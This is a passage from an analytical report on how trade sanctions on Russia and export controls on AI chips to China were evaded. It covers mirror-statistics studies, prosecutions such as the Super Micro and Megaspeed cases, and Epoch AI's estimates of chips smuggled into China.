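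The numbers in this example are invented. In 2021 Germany records exports of $10 million worth of engine parts to Kyrgyzstan, and Kyrgyz customs officers record imports of $10.4 million, slightly more because import figures include freight and insurance. In 2022 Germany records $40 million and Kyrgyzstan only $15 million. The ratio of recorded imports to recorded exports has fallen from 1.04 to about 0.38, and at least $25 million worth of parts is unaccounted for. If the lorries crossed Russia, they probably unloaded those parts there. Some of the parts that did reach Kyrgyzstan may also have gone on to Russia, since Kyrgyzstan had needed only about $10 million worth the year before. A rise in Kyrgyz exports of engine parts to Russia would be evidence of this.

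The ratio could also have fallen for an innocent reason, such as a change in Kyrgyz record-keeping. Suppose that the ratio fell by 10 percent for furniture, which is not sanctioned, on the same route, and did not change for engine parts sent to India. The ratio for engine parts sent to Kyrgyzstan fell by 64 percent, so most of that fall would be specific to sanctioned goods on a route through Russia. Economists call this a triple difference because it compares two periods, two kinds of product and two groups of countries.

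*Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) makes this comparison for thousands of products, using the logarithm of the ratio. It focuses on Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, which are in a customs union with Russia, so goods can cross between them with few checks. EU and British exports to Russia more than halved after the invasion, while exports to these three countries rose sharply. The increase was 20 to 45 percent larger for sanctioned goods than for others. New routes appeared within two to four months.

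About half of the additional goods, worth more than $2 billion in each of 2022 and 2023, never reached the country on their export papers. For one category of vehicle parts sent to Armenia and Kyrgyzstan, recorded imports were between 89 and 110 percent of recorded exports before the war, but only 30 percent in 2022. For certain engine parts, the figure fell from 95 to 17 percent. Declaring a false destination was cheap for exporters because the goods did not have to travel to Central Asia and back. The discrepancy also grew for unsanctioned goods, perhaps because many Western companies had voluntarily stopped selling to Russia and their customers there still wanted the products.

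*The Eurasian Roundabout* (2025), a later version of the paper, estimates that these routes offset less than 10 percent of the sanctions' impact. But for more than 450 products, the additional exports to the three countries came to over half of the drop in direct exports to Russia, and for portable computers they exceeded the whole drop. The trade was also large for Armenia and Kyrgyzstan, where the additional imports from advanced economies in 2022 were equivalent to 8 to 11 percent of national output.

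### How much reached Russia

Most of the replacement goods came from or through China and Hong Kong, where mirror statistics work less well. Russia's imports of high-priority goods fell to well under half their pre-war level in the first months after the invasion, then partly recovered in late 2022 as Chinese sales grew. China's share rose from 25–30 percent to at least 75 percent in the official figures. The KSE Institute concluded from this evidence in its first two trackers that total imports had fallen by more than half in value for an extended period, but it warned in both that the records were incomplete.

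The third tracker, KSE Institute's *Official trade statistics may not fully reflect the true volume* (2026), published in October, changed that conclusion by comparing the official figures with records of individual import transactions. Hong Kong's recorded exports of these goods to Russia had more than halved since the invasion, but the real volume may have doubled. For the first three tiers, which include the chips, the transaction records indicated three or four times as much trade as Hong Kong had reported. With these flows included, Russia's imports in 2023 may have equalled or exceeded the pre-war level before declining in 2024. China's own share was 50 to 70 percent, somewhat smaller than official figures suggested.

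Other evidence for 2023 supports the higher estimate. Hilgenstock, Ribakova and colleagues (2024) found that imports of battlefield goods were close to pre-war levels, partly through Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. In *Working Around Sanctions*, Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025) compared import volumes in 2021 and 2023 product by product. They found that countries outside the coalition had fully replaced the supplies Russia lost from coalition members for 73 percent of high-priority products and 37 percent of sanctioned products overall. Their measure weights all products equally, so it cannot show how much Russia imported in total, but the results are hard to reconcile with a collapse in supply.

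The KSE Institute estimates that microelectronics is the only tier in which Russian imports have consistently exceeded pre-war levels. The allies had ranked these goods first because Russia makes almost none of them and few other countries make them. The estimates for 2025 and 2026 are less reliable because outsiders have had less access to Russian customs records since 2023.

Trade figures usually show who sold a chip to Russia, not who made it. Hong Kong is mainly a trading centre, and Risinger and Hilgenstock think most of the processors and other integrated circuits that Russia buys there may still be coalition-made. Russian buyers could switch to Chinese or other Asian bearings or machine tools, but for chips they often seem to have found another seller of the same Western product.

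### Why enforcement was hard

A shipment of chips can be small and cheap and still supply many weapons. The Ukrainian anti-corruption group NAKO traced shipments from NuanQin Technology, a Shenzhen company that describes itself as a maker of "smart" sex toys. According to the Russian-language article *РФ закупает чипы для ВПК через Китай, маскируя их под секс-игрушки*, one consignment contained 10,000 integrated circuits worth $17,214, or about $1.72 each. Between January 2023 and February 2025, the company sent one Russian importer at least 30 consignments, worth about $425,900 in total. Such a parcel is far smaller and cheaper than a server with AI chips, and a customs officer would be unlikely to open it without a good reason.

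Diverted goods are also hard to find in trade statistics. Coalition countries sell so many of the listed goods to China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the Emirates that the amount Russia needs hardly shows. The same amount stands out in Kyrgyzstan, a small economy that had bought little before. The study of Central Asian routes by Chupilkin and colleagues therefore measured the part of the trade that was easiest to detect, which was probably not the largest.

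Chipmakers sell many of their products through distributors, which sell to other distributors and to thousands of small manufacturers. In one round in early 2024, BIS added 30 companies outside Russia to the Entity List for helping to supply Russia, 16 of them with operations in Turkey, according to BakerHostetler (2024). But the owners of a small trading company can register another one, as Richard Müller did in the Cold War, and the new company has a clean record until someone investigates it. In December 2024, Senator Richard Blumenthal complained to the commerce secretary that Russia was still getting Texas Instruments components through front companies in Hong Kong, according to Fortune (2024).

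The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, chaired by Blumenthal, spent a year examining AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments. Its majority staff published their findings in September 2024 as *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia’s War in Ukraine*. They called the industry's efforts to improve compliance "abjectly lacking", in a passage quoted by the data company Kharon. They wrote that some companies had done "the bare minimum required by law", with cursory checks on customers and little interest in what their distributors did.

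Critics who make this argument partly concede the companies' best defence, which is that US rules let a seller who sees no red flag accept what the customer says. A chipmaker could therefore do very little and still comply. Chipmakers can go further by asking distributors to disclose who their customers are and by cutting off distributors whose goods keep turning up in wreckage, though neither step would reveal a false buyer several sales later.

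A second report, in December, called the efforts of the regulator, BIS, to keep advanced US chips from Russia and China "inadequate" and said the agency needed more money. In a letter to the commerce secretary, Blumenthal (2024) added that BIS should make full use of the powers it already had. Penalties have remained small. Between January 2025 and November 2026, the Commerce Department fined six firms a total of $5.6 million over exports to Russia, according to YAC News. The average fine was less than Digital paid in 1984, even before adjusting for inflation.

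### Threats against banks

US officials had more success when they threatened the banks that handled the payments. Secondary sanctions punish people or companies in third countries for dealing with a sanctioned country, even if they broke no law at home. In December 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14114, which allowed the Treasury to impose secondary sanctions on foreign banks that processed transactions for Russia's arms industry. A bank that loses access to the US financial system can no longer handle most dollar payments, and few banks would risk that for the fees on a shipment of electronics. Banks are also far fewer than trading companies and harder to replace quickly.

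India is the clearest example. In 2023 Russia imported between $1 million and $10 million of tier 3.A electronics from India in an average month. By June 2024 the monthly figure had reached $69 million. In July the US deputy treasury secretary, Wally Adeyemo, reportedly warned India's banking association about such transactions. Imports rose to $137 million in August, perhaps because of orders already under way, then fell to $7 million in September. Risinger and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to the threat of secondary sanctions, and less to Russian and Indian attempts to balance their trade. They report that similar warnings changed behaviour in Central Asia.

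Chupilkin and colleagues found related evidence from before the executive order. The additional exports of sanctioned goods to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan were much smaller for products usually sold with letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay once the seller presents the right shipping documents. The banks on both sides of these sales must check the parties. The EU's February 2023 restriction on the transit of dual-use goods through Russia also had some effect. Over that year, fewer of these goods went missing on the way to the three countries than expected from the trend for unsanctioned goods.

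How long the pressure lasted depended on the country. India's exports fell almost at once, but a report described by IntelliNews found that shipments of some high-priority goods to Russia from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan rose again in 2025. China's total trade with Russia fell by 9 percent in the first nine months of 2025, according to Fortune (2025). By the first half of 2026 it was growing by more than 20 percent a year and was on course for a record, according to BOFIT's *China-Russia bilateral goods trade increased rapidly in the first half* (2026). Those figures include oil and cars, so they are weak evidence about chips, but they do not suggest that Chinese banks as a whole were still avoiding Russian business.

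China is the hardest country to influence because it has more to offer Russia and more ways to retaliate. Deryugina and Shepotylo (2026), in *China's Support for Russia*, estimate that it supplies close to 60 percent of Russia's imports. They want the EU, which bought about $560 billion of Chinese goods in 2025, to offer China better market access in return for a verified end to military-related supplies to Russia, and to penalize China if those supplies continue. They also advise Europe to stockpile critical minerals first. That seems sensible given China's earlier restrictions on rare earths, and the need for such a precaution helps explain why European governments have been slow to try this approach.

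### Higher prices and worse goods

People who accept that the goods got through often argue that Russia paid much more for them. Emlinger and Lefebvre found that Russia's import prices rose by 13 percent on average after the invasion, and by 122 percent for high-priority goods from countries outside the coalition. Transport and insurance costs for those goods also rose by 53 percent relative to the price of the goods. In the Bank of Finland study *From sanctions to price surges*, Korhonen and Simola (2025) found that sanctioned goods had become more expensive even when they came from countries that had not imposed sanctions. Fortune reports that Turkish sellers raised their prices for such goods by 25 to 55 percent compared with their other exports. Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions* reports that the dollar value of Russia's imports of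 Chinese ball bearings was 76 percent higher in 2024 than in 2021 while the volume was 13 percent lower, which means Russia was paying about twice as much for the same quantity.

Risinger and Hilgenstock report the highest figure. They found that in 2025 Russia paid China about 300 percent more for high-priority goods than China's other customers did, though Russia was already paying China a premium in 2021. They put the premium across all of Russia's suppliers at less than 50 percent for most of the war. Both figures can be true because they use different benchmarks. Suppose a Chinese bearing normally costs $2 and the average bearing on the world market costs $7. A Russian buyer who pays $8 for the Chinese one is paying 300 percent above China's usual price but only 14 percent above the world price. Risinger and Hilgenstock caution that their results depend heavily on how they treat extreme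 values and combine different products.

Korhonen and Simola treat the price increases as strong evidence that sanctions limited Russia's access to critical goods, but wartime demand would also raise prices. Russia's arms factories needed more bearings and electronics after 2022, and the allies chose the goods on their lists because they are the ones an army wants most. Some of the increase would probably have occurred without controls.

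The effect of higher prices also depends on the goods. If Russia had to pay four times the price for NuanQin's $1.72 chips, each would cost about $5 more, which is trivial compared with the cost of a missile. The same markup is a serious expense for computer-controlled machine tools, which the coalition's manufacturers make best. Russia still imported more of these tools than before the war, though the premium over China's usual price settled near 300 percent. Overall imports of industrial equipment fell by roughly half in 2024, according to The Insider, though some may have entered undeclared.

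The evidence on the quality of Russia's imports is indirect. Before the invasion, goods from the countries that later imposed sanctions cost on average 78 percent more than similar goods from elsewhere. Russia then switched to the cheaper sources, and Emlinger and Lefebvre infer that it was getting lower quality. That is likely for machine tools, where a less accurate machine makes worse parts, but less likely for chips that a Hong Kong trader bought from a Western distributor and resold, because they are the same chips the distributor sells elsewhere.

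There is a strong case that the controls failed to deny Russia the microelectronics it needed. Defenders of the controls can reply that a country at war would have bought far more at pre-war prices, and the KSE Institute makes a version of this argument. Nobody has measured how many more missiles and drones Russia would have built without the controls. There is better evidence that the controls raised Russia's costs, but the increases fell mostly on machinery and mechanical parts, and much of the extra money went to Chinese exporters as profit.

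Russia has also bought AI chips in this way, though apparently in small quantities. NV (2026) reported on 5 December that the Finnish broadcaster Yle had found that Russian companies had acquired more than €100 million worth of Nvidia products since the invasion through a network of over 300 companies. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identified Chinese resellers offering Russian customers restricted Nvidia chips from warehouses in Hong Kong. One reseller claimed to get them from Malaysia. Russia's known purchases over almost five years are worth about as much as the largest single sale of smuggled servers in China mentioned earlier.

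## Nvidia servers diverted to China through Southeast Asia

The consignment of 10,000 chips that a Shenzhen company sent to Russia cost about as much as a used car. A server with eight advanced AI chips costs many times more, and a Chinese company that wants to train large AI models needs thousands of them. Trade on that scale involves purchase orders, warehouses and many people, so it leaves more evidence for investigators to find. In a joint statement, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) counted 17 defendants in six investigations of chip smuggling under the Trump administration by mid-November 2026. The largest case concerns servers made by Super Micro Computer, of San Jose, California. It has not gone to trial, so most of what the public knows about it comes from prosecutors.

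### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three men with conspiring to send Super Micro servers to China without a licence. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Super Micro, sat on its board and was its senior vice president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

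The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* summarises the allegations. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives at a company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers from Super Micro as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Neither the defendants nor Super Micro had a licence for any of these shipments.

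Super Micro's staff had to approve these orders. Prosecutors say that the defendants and Company-1's executives prepared false records showing Company-1 as the final user and misled Super Micro's export compliance team. If the allegations are true, a member of Super Micro's board knew where the servers were going, whereas in the usual account of diversion only the middlemen know. That knowledge would also change the legal position of the first sale. A shipment to a Southeast Asian company may need no licence, but a seller who knows that the goods will continue to China needs one from the start.

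In the March announcement, prosecutors allege that "massive quantities" went to China, but the only amount they give for diverted goods is at least $510 million, for the period from late April to mid-May 2025. News reports often give the amount diverted as $2.5 billion, which is the approximate value of everything Company-1 bought from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025. If, for illustration, an eight-chip server cost $300,000, $510 million would buy 1,700 servers, which would contain 13,600 chips and weigh at least 170 tonnes without packaging.

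### Replicas in the warehouse

Company-1 still had to be able to show the servers to anyone who came to check. Prosecutors say the defendants set out thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working copies of Super Micro's products, at places where Company-1 was supposedly storing its purchases. Super Micro's auditors visited one rented warehouse in August 2025, after the real servers had gone to China.

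The defendants allegedly reused some of the copies when the US Commerce Department came to inspect. Prosecutors say that before the visit, Sun and another broker unpacked the copies, used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers, and repacked the copies in the manufacturer's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing this. Prosecutors describe it as an attempt to pass the inspection but do not say whether it succeeded.

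An inspector who counts boxes and compares serial numbers checks only where the servers are, and Company-1 allegedly prepared for that kind of inspection. The servers' use should have been harder to fake. Because newer chips come out every year or so, a company that meant to use hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers would lose money each month they spent in storage. A warehouse full of new AI servers should therefore have prompted questions, although there can be innocent reasons for storing them, such as a data centre that is behind schedule or has no power yet.

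### Sun's guilty plea and the charge against Shao

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). He admitted four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The charges announced in March had not included obstruction. The same report dates the start of the alleged scheme to around October 2023, when BIS tightened its chip rules.

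By pleading guilty to conspiracy, Sun in effect admitted that at least one other person was involved, since a conspiracy requires two or more people. The plea does not establish who else was involved or how many servers reached China, and US courts do not treat one defendant's guilty plea as evidence against another. Liaw has pleaded not guilty.

On 8 December prosecutors unsealed an indictment that replaced the earlier one and added a fourth man, Shuwei "Sam" Shao. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) accuses him of conspiring with Liaw, Chang and others, partly on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud-computing company. Shao owns several Chinese companies, including one that develops components for missile and radar systems, according to the department's account in The Korea Times' *US indicts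 three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that he paid for servers for Megaspeed and its customers, coordinated their shipment to China, and placed orders through his own companies to hide who wanted the goods.

The new indictment also describes what allegedly happened after Super Micro tried to stop selling to Megaspeed. Shao and Liaw had visited a US manufacturer's office in California together in early January 2025. Around the end of February, Super Micro put a compliance hold on Megaspeed, which barred staff from selling to it. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) summarises prosecutors' account of what followed. Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass the company's checks. Liaw then asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers for Shao, and wrote in a text message that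 the real buyer was Megaspeed. On about 1 April, Liaw thanked Shao for "bringing big business". In July, after Nvidia had also stopped sales to Megaspeed, Liaw urged Shao to order 256 more servers quickly.

If prosecutors can prove this, the hold failed for much the same reason that blacklists failed against Richard Müller in the 1980s. It applied only to a named customer, so someone else could place the order. A sale to a Japanese company would normally need no licence and attract little suspicion. Müller had to hide his ownership of new firms from Digital's staff, but Liaw allegedly knew which customer his own company had refused.

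Company-1 seems to be a different firm from Megaspeed. Super Micro says it blocked Megaspeed from February 2025, but it was still auditing Company-1's purchases that August. The $2.5 billion therefore does not measure Megaspeed's purchases.

| Person or company | Legal position on 8 December 2026 | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Ting-Wei Sun | Pleaded guilty in October | Admits four counts |
| Yih-Shyan Liaw | Charged with three conspiracies, awaiting trial | Pleaded not guilty |
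| Ruei-Tsang Chang | Charged with three conspiracies, fugitive | No plea |
| Shuwei Shao | Charged with three conspiracies, fugitive | No plea |
| Super Micro | Not charged | Blames "three rogue individuals" |
| Megaspeed | Not charged, under criminal investigation | Says that its business is "legitimate and lawful" |

*Sources: The Straits Times; China Economic Review; KSL.*

Super Micro says in its defence that the three men subverted its compliance process, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S'pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). Prosecutors also describe the compliance team as a target of the deception. But one of the three was a founder and board member. Compliance staff at most companies would find it hard to doubt a large order that such a person supported, and they could hardly rely on the sales department to tell them the truth.

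Conspiring to violate export controls carries up to 20 years in prison, a far heavier penalty than the fines and deportation that ended several of the older cases. But it is less of a threat to people US officials cannot arrest. Two of the four men are fugitives, and the authorities believe Shao is in China.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, which buys servers and rents out their computing power, attracted suspicion well before prosecutors described its business in an indictment. According to the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Commerce officials noticed suspicious activity while monitoring for chip diversion and opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025, they asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June. That month, BIS agents and Singaporean officers carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed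 Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation.

The two departments published this chronology on 16 November 2026 to answer what they called inaccurate reporting, and they presented it as a success. It also shows how slow such an investigation can be. Commerce began looking into Megaspeed at least four months, and possibly more than a year, before it asked Nvidia for the sales records. Super Micro had stopped selling to Megaspeed about three months before that request.

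According to reporting quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap is the best-known evidence about Megaspeed, and it leaves about 50,000 processors, or 37 percent of the imports, unaccounted for. Some could have been in transit, in storage, or at sites Nvidia had not visited, and Megaspeed could have sold some lawfully to other companies in the region. The joint statement gives no count of chips, so the US government has not publicly endorsed these numbers.

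A count of this kind can also be too high. If Company-1 really did show its visitors thousands of copies, a count of machines in a warehouse may include some that do not work. Nobody has alleged that Megaspeed did this, but the reliability of the 86,000 figure depends on the inspections behind it.

Prosecutors now allege more than the gap in the counts alone would justify. They say Megaspeed presents itself as a lawful cloud business but also helps move Nvidia technology illegally to China, according to KSL's *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips*, an Associated Press report. They have not charged Megaspeed, which says it follows US export rules and is conducting an internal inquiry.

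Singapore's police found no offence, although they warned Alice Huang and barred her from returning to the country, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), which adds that investigations continue. Their finding is compatible with the US position, because the licence requirement at issue is American and Singapore's police enforce Singapore's law. Renting computing time to Chinese customers was generally lawful until November 2026, so having such customers does not show that Megaspeed sent them any servers.

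### Jensen Huang's testimony

Megaspeed became a political issue in November 2026 because of revelations that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with Alice Huang, whom US officials have accused of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the accusation. Jensen Huang resigned, and Nvidia's board reinstated him less than two weeks later. The December indictment neither names Alice Huang nor accuses her of wrongdoing.

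Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, told him the committee wanted to establish "who knew what and when they knew it" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Scott also said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of raising Nvidia's profits for years at the expense of national security and of lying to justify chip sales to China.

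Huang said he now believed that computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that he also said Nvidia had complied with export controls. He told lawmakers that he did not believe Megaspeed had diverted Nvidia's chips but that he would "get to the bottom" of the question, according to KSL. Five days later, prosecutors unsealed their allegation that Megaspeed had diverted them.

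Huang's first two statements can both be true, because a seller that sees no red flag may accept what the customer says. In the Super Micro case, Nvidia was also one step further from the buyer, because another company built Nvidia's chips into servers and sold them. Prosecutors describe Nvidia's technology as the target of the deception. Attorney General Todd Blanche said on 6 December that the Justice Department had no evidence that Huang had broken the law.

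The dispute is therefore about what Nvidia knew and when. Huang's critics can point out that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed only after Commerce had asked for its records, about four months after Super Micro had acted. Nvidia's defenders can reply that it stopped more than a year before the scandal, and that it had catalogued the chips at Megaspeed's sites although no rule required it to track every one. Nvidia does not appear to consider the matter closed. The Straits Times reports that it told the US securities regulator in early December that its quarterly report would be late because it was examining possible export control violations and reviewing its disclosures.

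### Smaller cases, and buyers inside the United States

In several other cases the first buyer was an American company. In November 2025 the Justice Department announced charges against four people over Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, that prosecutors say never handled any real estate. They allege that the defendants used it to buy Nvidia chips and sent 400 A100s, an older model than the H100, to China through Malaysia and Thailand between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more shipments, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and another of 50 H200s.

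The Hao Global case was much larger. The Texas company and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports, the Justice Department announced that December. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, using shipping papers that misdescribed the goods and hid their destination. The total includes attempts, so less than $160 million worth may have reached China.

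On 1 October 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles. The Department of Justice accuses him of using false paperwork and shipments through third countries to send servers to China (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer*, 2026). An FBI official said Lui had allegedly sold them to the Chinese government. In most other cases, the known or suspected customers are companies.

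A sale from one American company to another is not an export, so it needs no licence and BIS receives no application. The seller should still look out for red flags. BIS's guidance gives the example of a bakery that orders lasers, and a property company that orders AI chips is at least as odd. But many small technology firms have ordinary reasons to buy servers. The buyer breaks the law later, by shipping the goods abroad under a false description. Customs officers can intervene at that point if they know which of the many boxes of electronics leaving the country to open.

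Authorities in Asia have also begun to act. Prosecutors in the Taiwanese port city of Keelung have brought an indictment, and Malaysia made a seizure in October 2026. These cases matter partly because local officers can search premises that BIS agents can enter only with the host government's cooperation.

### How the goods got past the checks

In all these schemes, someone allegedly bought the chips or servers in a sale that looked lawful and lied about who would use them or where they would go. The most useful evidence seems to have come from outside the trade documents, as it did in the Toshiba and Khan cases. Prosecutors rely heavily on text messages in the case against Liaw and Shao, and they had camera footage of the warehouse in the case against Sun. Commerce officials began to investigate Megaspeed after their own monitoring detected suspicious activity.

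The known cases may be unrepresentative. Prosecutors can build a case most easily when a scheme involves American companies, American residents or messages they can obtain. A diversion arranged entirely between a distributor in Asia and a reseller in Hong Kong would be harder to detect and prosecute, even if US law covered the goods. The sums in the indictments are therefore a poor basis for estimating how many chips have reached China.

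The inspections' timing was as serious a weakness as their quality. Prosecutors allege that more than half a billion dollars' worth of servers went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025, but Super Micro's auditors did not visit the warehouse until August. If they had recognised the copies at once, they could have stopped further sales to Company-1 and given investigators an earlier start, but they could not have recovered the servers shipped that spring.

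## How many AI chips have been smuggled into China

Nobody has counted the AI chips smuggled into China. Researchers start from indictments and news reports, which cover only the schemes that someone noticed, and estimate the rest. The most detailed estimate, from Epoch AI in April 2026, has a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025 and a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI also estimates that China obtained roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents by legal purchase or from its own manufacturers. Smuggled chips would then make up a third of the country's AI computing capacity at the median, about a fifth at the bottom of the range and more than half at the top.

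Epoch AI made two estimates and combined them. One starts from chips that left legitimate sales channels outside China, and the other starts from the sellers who offer such chips inside the country. A smuggled chip has to pass through both stages, so the two totals should roughly agree. Both estimates leave out chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres.

### Scaling up from the known cases

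For the diversion estimate, Epoch AI listed 12 alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. They involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro case accounts for about 141,000 H100-equivalents and Megaspeed for 111,000, together nearly 90 percent of the total. Most of the other cases are far smaller. Hao Global, whose owner pleaded guilty, contributes only the 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China.

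Some allegations will turn out to be false or exaggerated, and some smuggling never comes to light. The model therefore multiplies the alleged total by a reporting accuracy, with a median of 80 percent, and divides it by a detection rate, with a median of about 25 percent. A detection rate of 25 percent means that for every chip investigators and journalists found, they missed three. With the two medians, the calculation is:

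282,000 × 0.80 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 902,000 H100-equivalents

The published median for the diversion side is only about 530,000, mainly because the model also discounts individual cases. It assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion in Super Micro servers reached China. Prosecutors have given a figure for only about a fifth of that amount, but they also say most of the servers went to China. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, adds that the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity. The reported buyer is in Thailand, where total capacity is a few hundred megawatts.

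The evidence against Megaspeed is weaker, so the model assumes that anywhere from none to all of the company's 50,000 unlocated chips went to China. Taking the middle of both ranges reduces the starting total from 282,000 to about 191,000, and the result from 902,000 to 612,000. The remaining difference between 612,000 and 530,000 presumably comes from discounts on the smaller cases and from how the model combines its uncertain inputs.

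| Detection rate | Every allegation counted in full | Super Micro and Megaspeed discounted |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 2.26 million | 1.53 million |
| 25 percent | 902,000 | 612,000 |
| 60 percent | 376,000 | 255,000 |
| 80 percent | 282,000 | 191,000 |

*H100-equivalents, with a reporting accuracy of 80 percent. Simplified calculation from Epoch AI's inputs.*

Epoch AI's 90 percent range for the diversion side is 180,000 to 1.6 million, close to the right-hand column's figures for detection rates of 80 and 10 percent. Uncertainty about the detection rate alone could therefore produce nearly the whole range. Epoch AI gives its 90 percent range for the detection rate as 10 to 80 percent in the main text but 10 to 60 percent in a footnote. The discrepancy hardly affects the median, but it does affect how low the total could plausibly be.

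Epoch AI based its detection rate partly on estimates that about 25 percent of tax evasion and 33 percent of corporate fraud come to light, and not on data about chips. It chose a higher rate than for drug smuggling because an investigator who catches a repeat offender can often trace earlier shipments. That is sensible, but applying one rate to a list dominated by two cases is risky. A 25 percent rate implies that the undetected schemes are together three times as large as the known ones. If big schemes are easier to notice because they need warehouses and many staff, the undetected ones may be mostly small, which would make the estimate of total smuggling too high. The estimate could also be too low, since schemes without American participants are harder to detect.

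### Counting sellers inside China

The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Much of its method comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Grunewald and Fist assumed that 38 to 150 sellers each sold between 17 and 1,000 chips a month in 2024. Epoch AI kept those figures for 2024. It also assumed that such sellers handle about 82 percent of smuggled chips and that companies arranging their own imports bring in the rest.

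If 75 sellers each sold 1,500 chips a year, values near the middle of both ranges, they would sell 112,500 chips. Dividing by 0.82 gives a total of about 137,000. But 38 sellers at the lowest volume would sell fewer than 8,000 chips a year, and 150 at the highest would sell 1.8 million.

There is some evidence for the number of sellers. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors online in July 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. A month later, the New York Times found nearly 100 shops and spoke to 11. Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese platforms and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for single chips. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per single-chip listing. If every listing had that much stock, the total would be around 100,000 chips. Grunewald and Fist call these data patchy and probably unreliable. Some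 listings may be fake or advertise the same stock as another seller's, and large buyers probably deal with suppliers directly.

Much less is known about how many chips each seller moves. News reports suggest an average of around 200 a year, but also describe single deals for 2,000 to 4,800. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a congressional committee cites The Information's interviews with people in eight smuggling networks. Each network provided evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million. At $50,000 a chip, the price in one reported order, that is at least 2,000 chips per network. Reporters are more likely to hear about large deals, so the typical seller may be much smaller.

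For 2025, Epoch AI widened its estimate of the number of sellers to between 20 and 200, because fewer reports that year had counted them. It also allowed for much larger volumes between April and July, when the United States was blocking the H20. The Financial Times had reported that more than $1 billion worth of restricted chips was sold in China in those months, almost $400 million of it by one company.

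The resale side has a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI gave the diversion side more weight because it rests on specific cases, yet the combined median of 660,000 is closer to the resale figure. This is because the model draws thousands of possible totals from each side and averages them in pairs, and a few very large values on both sides raise the median of those averages. For example, if each side were equally likely to produce 200, 500 or 2,000, each would have a median of 500, but averaging one draw from each would give nine equally likely results with a median of 1,100.

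Averaging also narrows the range, because the two estimates are rarely both very high or both very low. The narrower range is justified only if their errors are unrelated. But both estimates include five of the same smaller cases, and the $1 billion of chips reported by the Financial Times may include some of the servers in the Super Micro indictment. The published range is therefore probably somewhat too narrow.

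### Other estimates

Grunewald and Fist's own median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 chips. Besides small sellers, they considered a second route, in which smugglers set up real cloud companies in South or Southeast Asia, order 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year through each and send some of them to China. They gave this only about a 20 percent chance of being a major route in 2024. The allegations about Megaspeed, if true, fit this route fairly well. However, Grunewald and Fist expected their numbers to understate the difficulty of smuggling, because they had looked at how a large operation could succeed rather than how it could fail.

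*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, gives a cumulative estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China. It takes the 2024 figure from CNAS and adds 312,000 for 2025 from a similar simulation. Its range of 193,500 to 1,345,000 comes from adding the low ends of the two years and then the high ends, which makes the range too wide unless the estimates for both years are wrong in the same direction.

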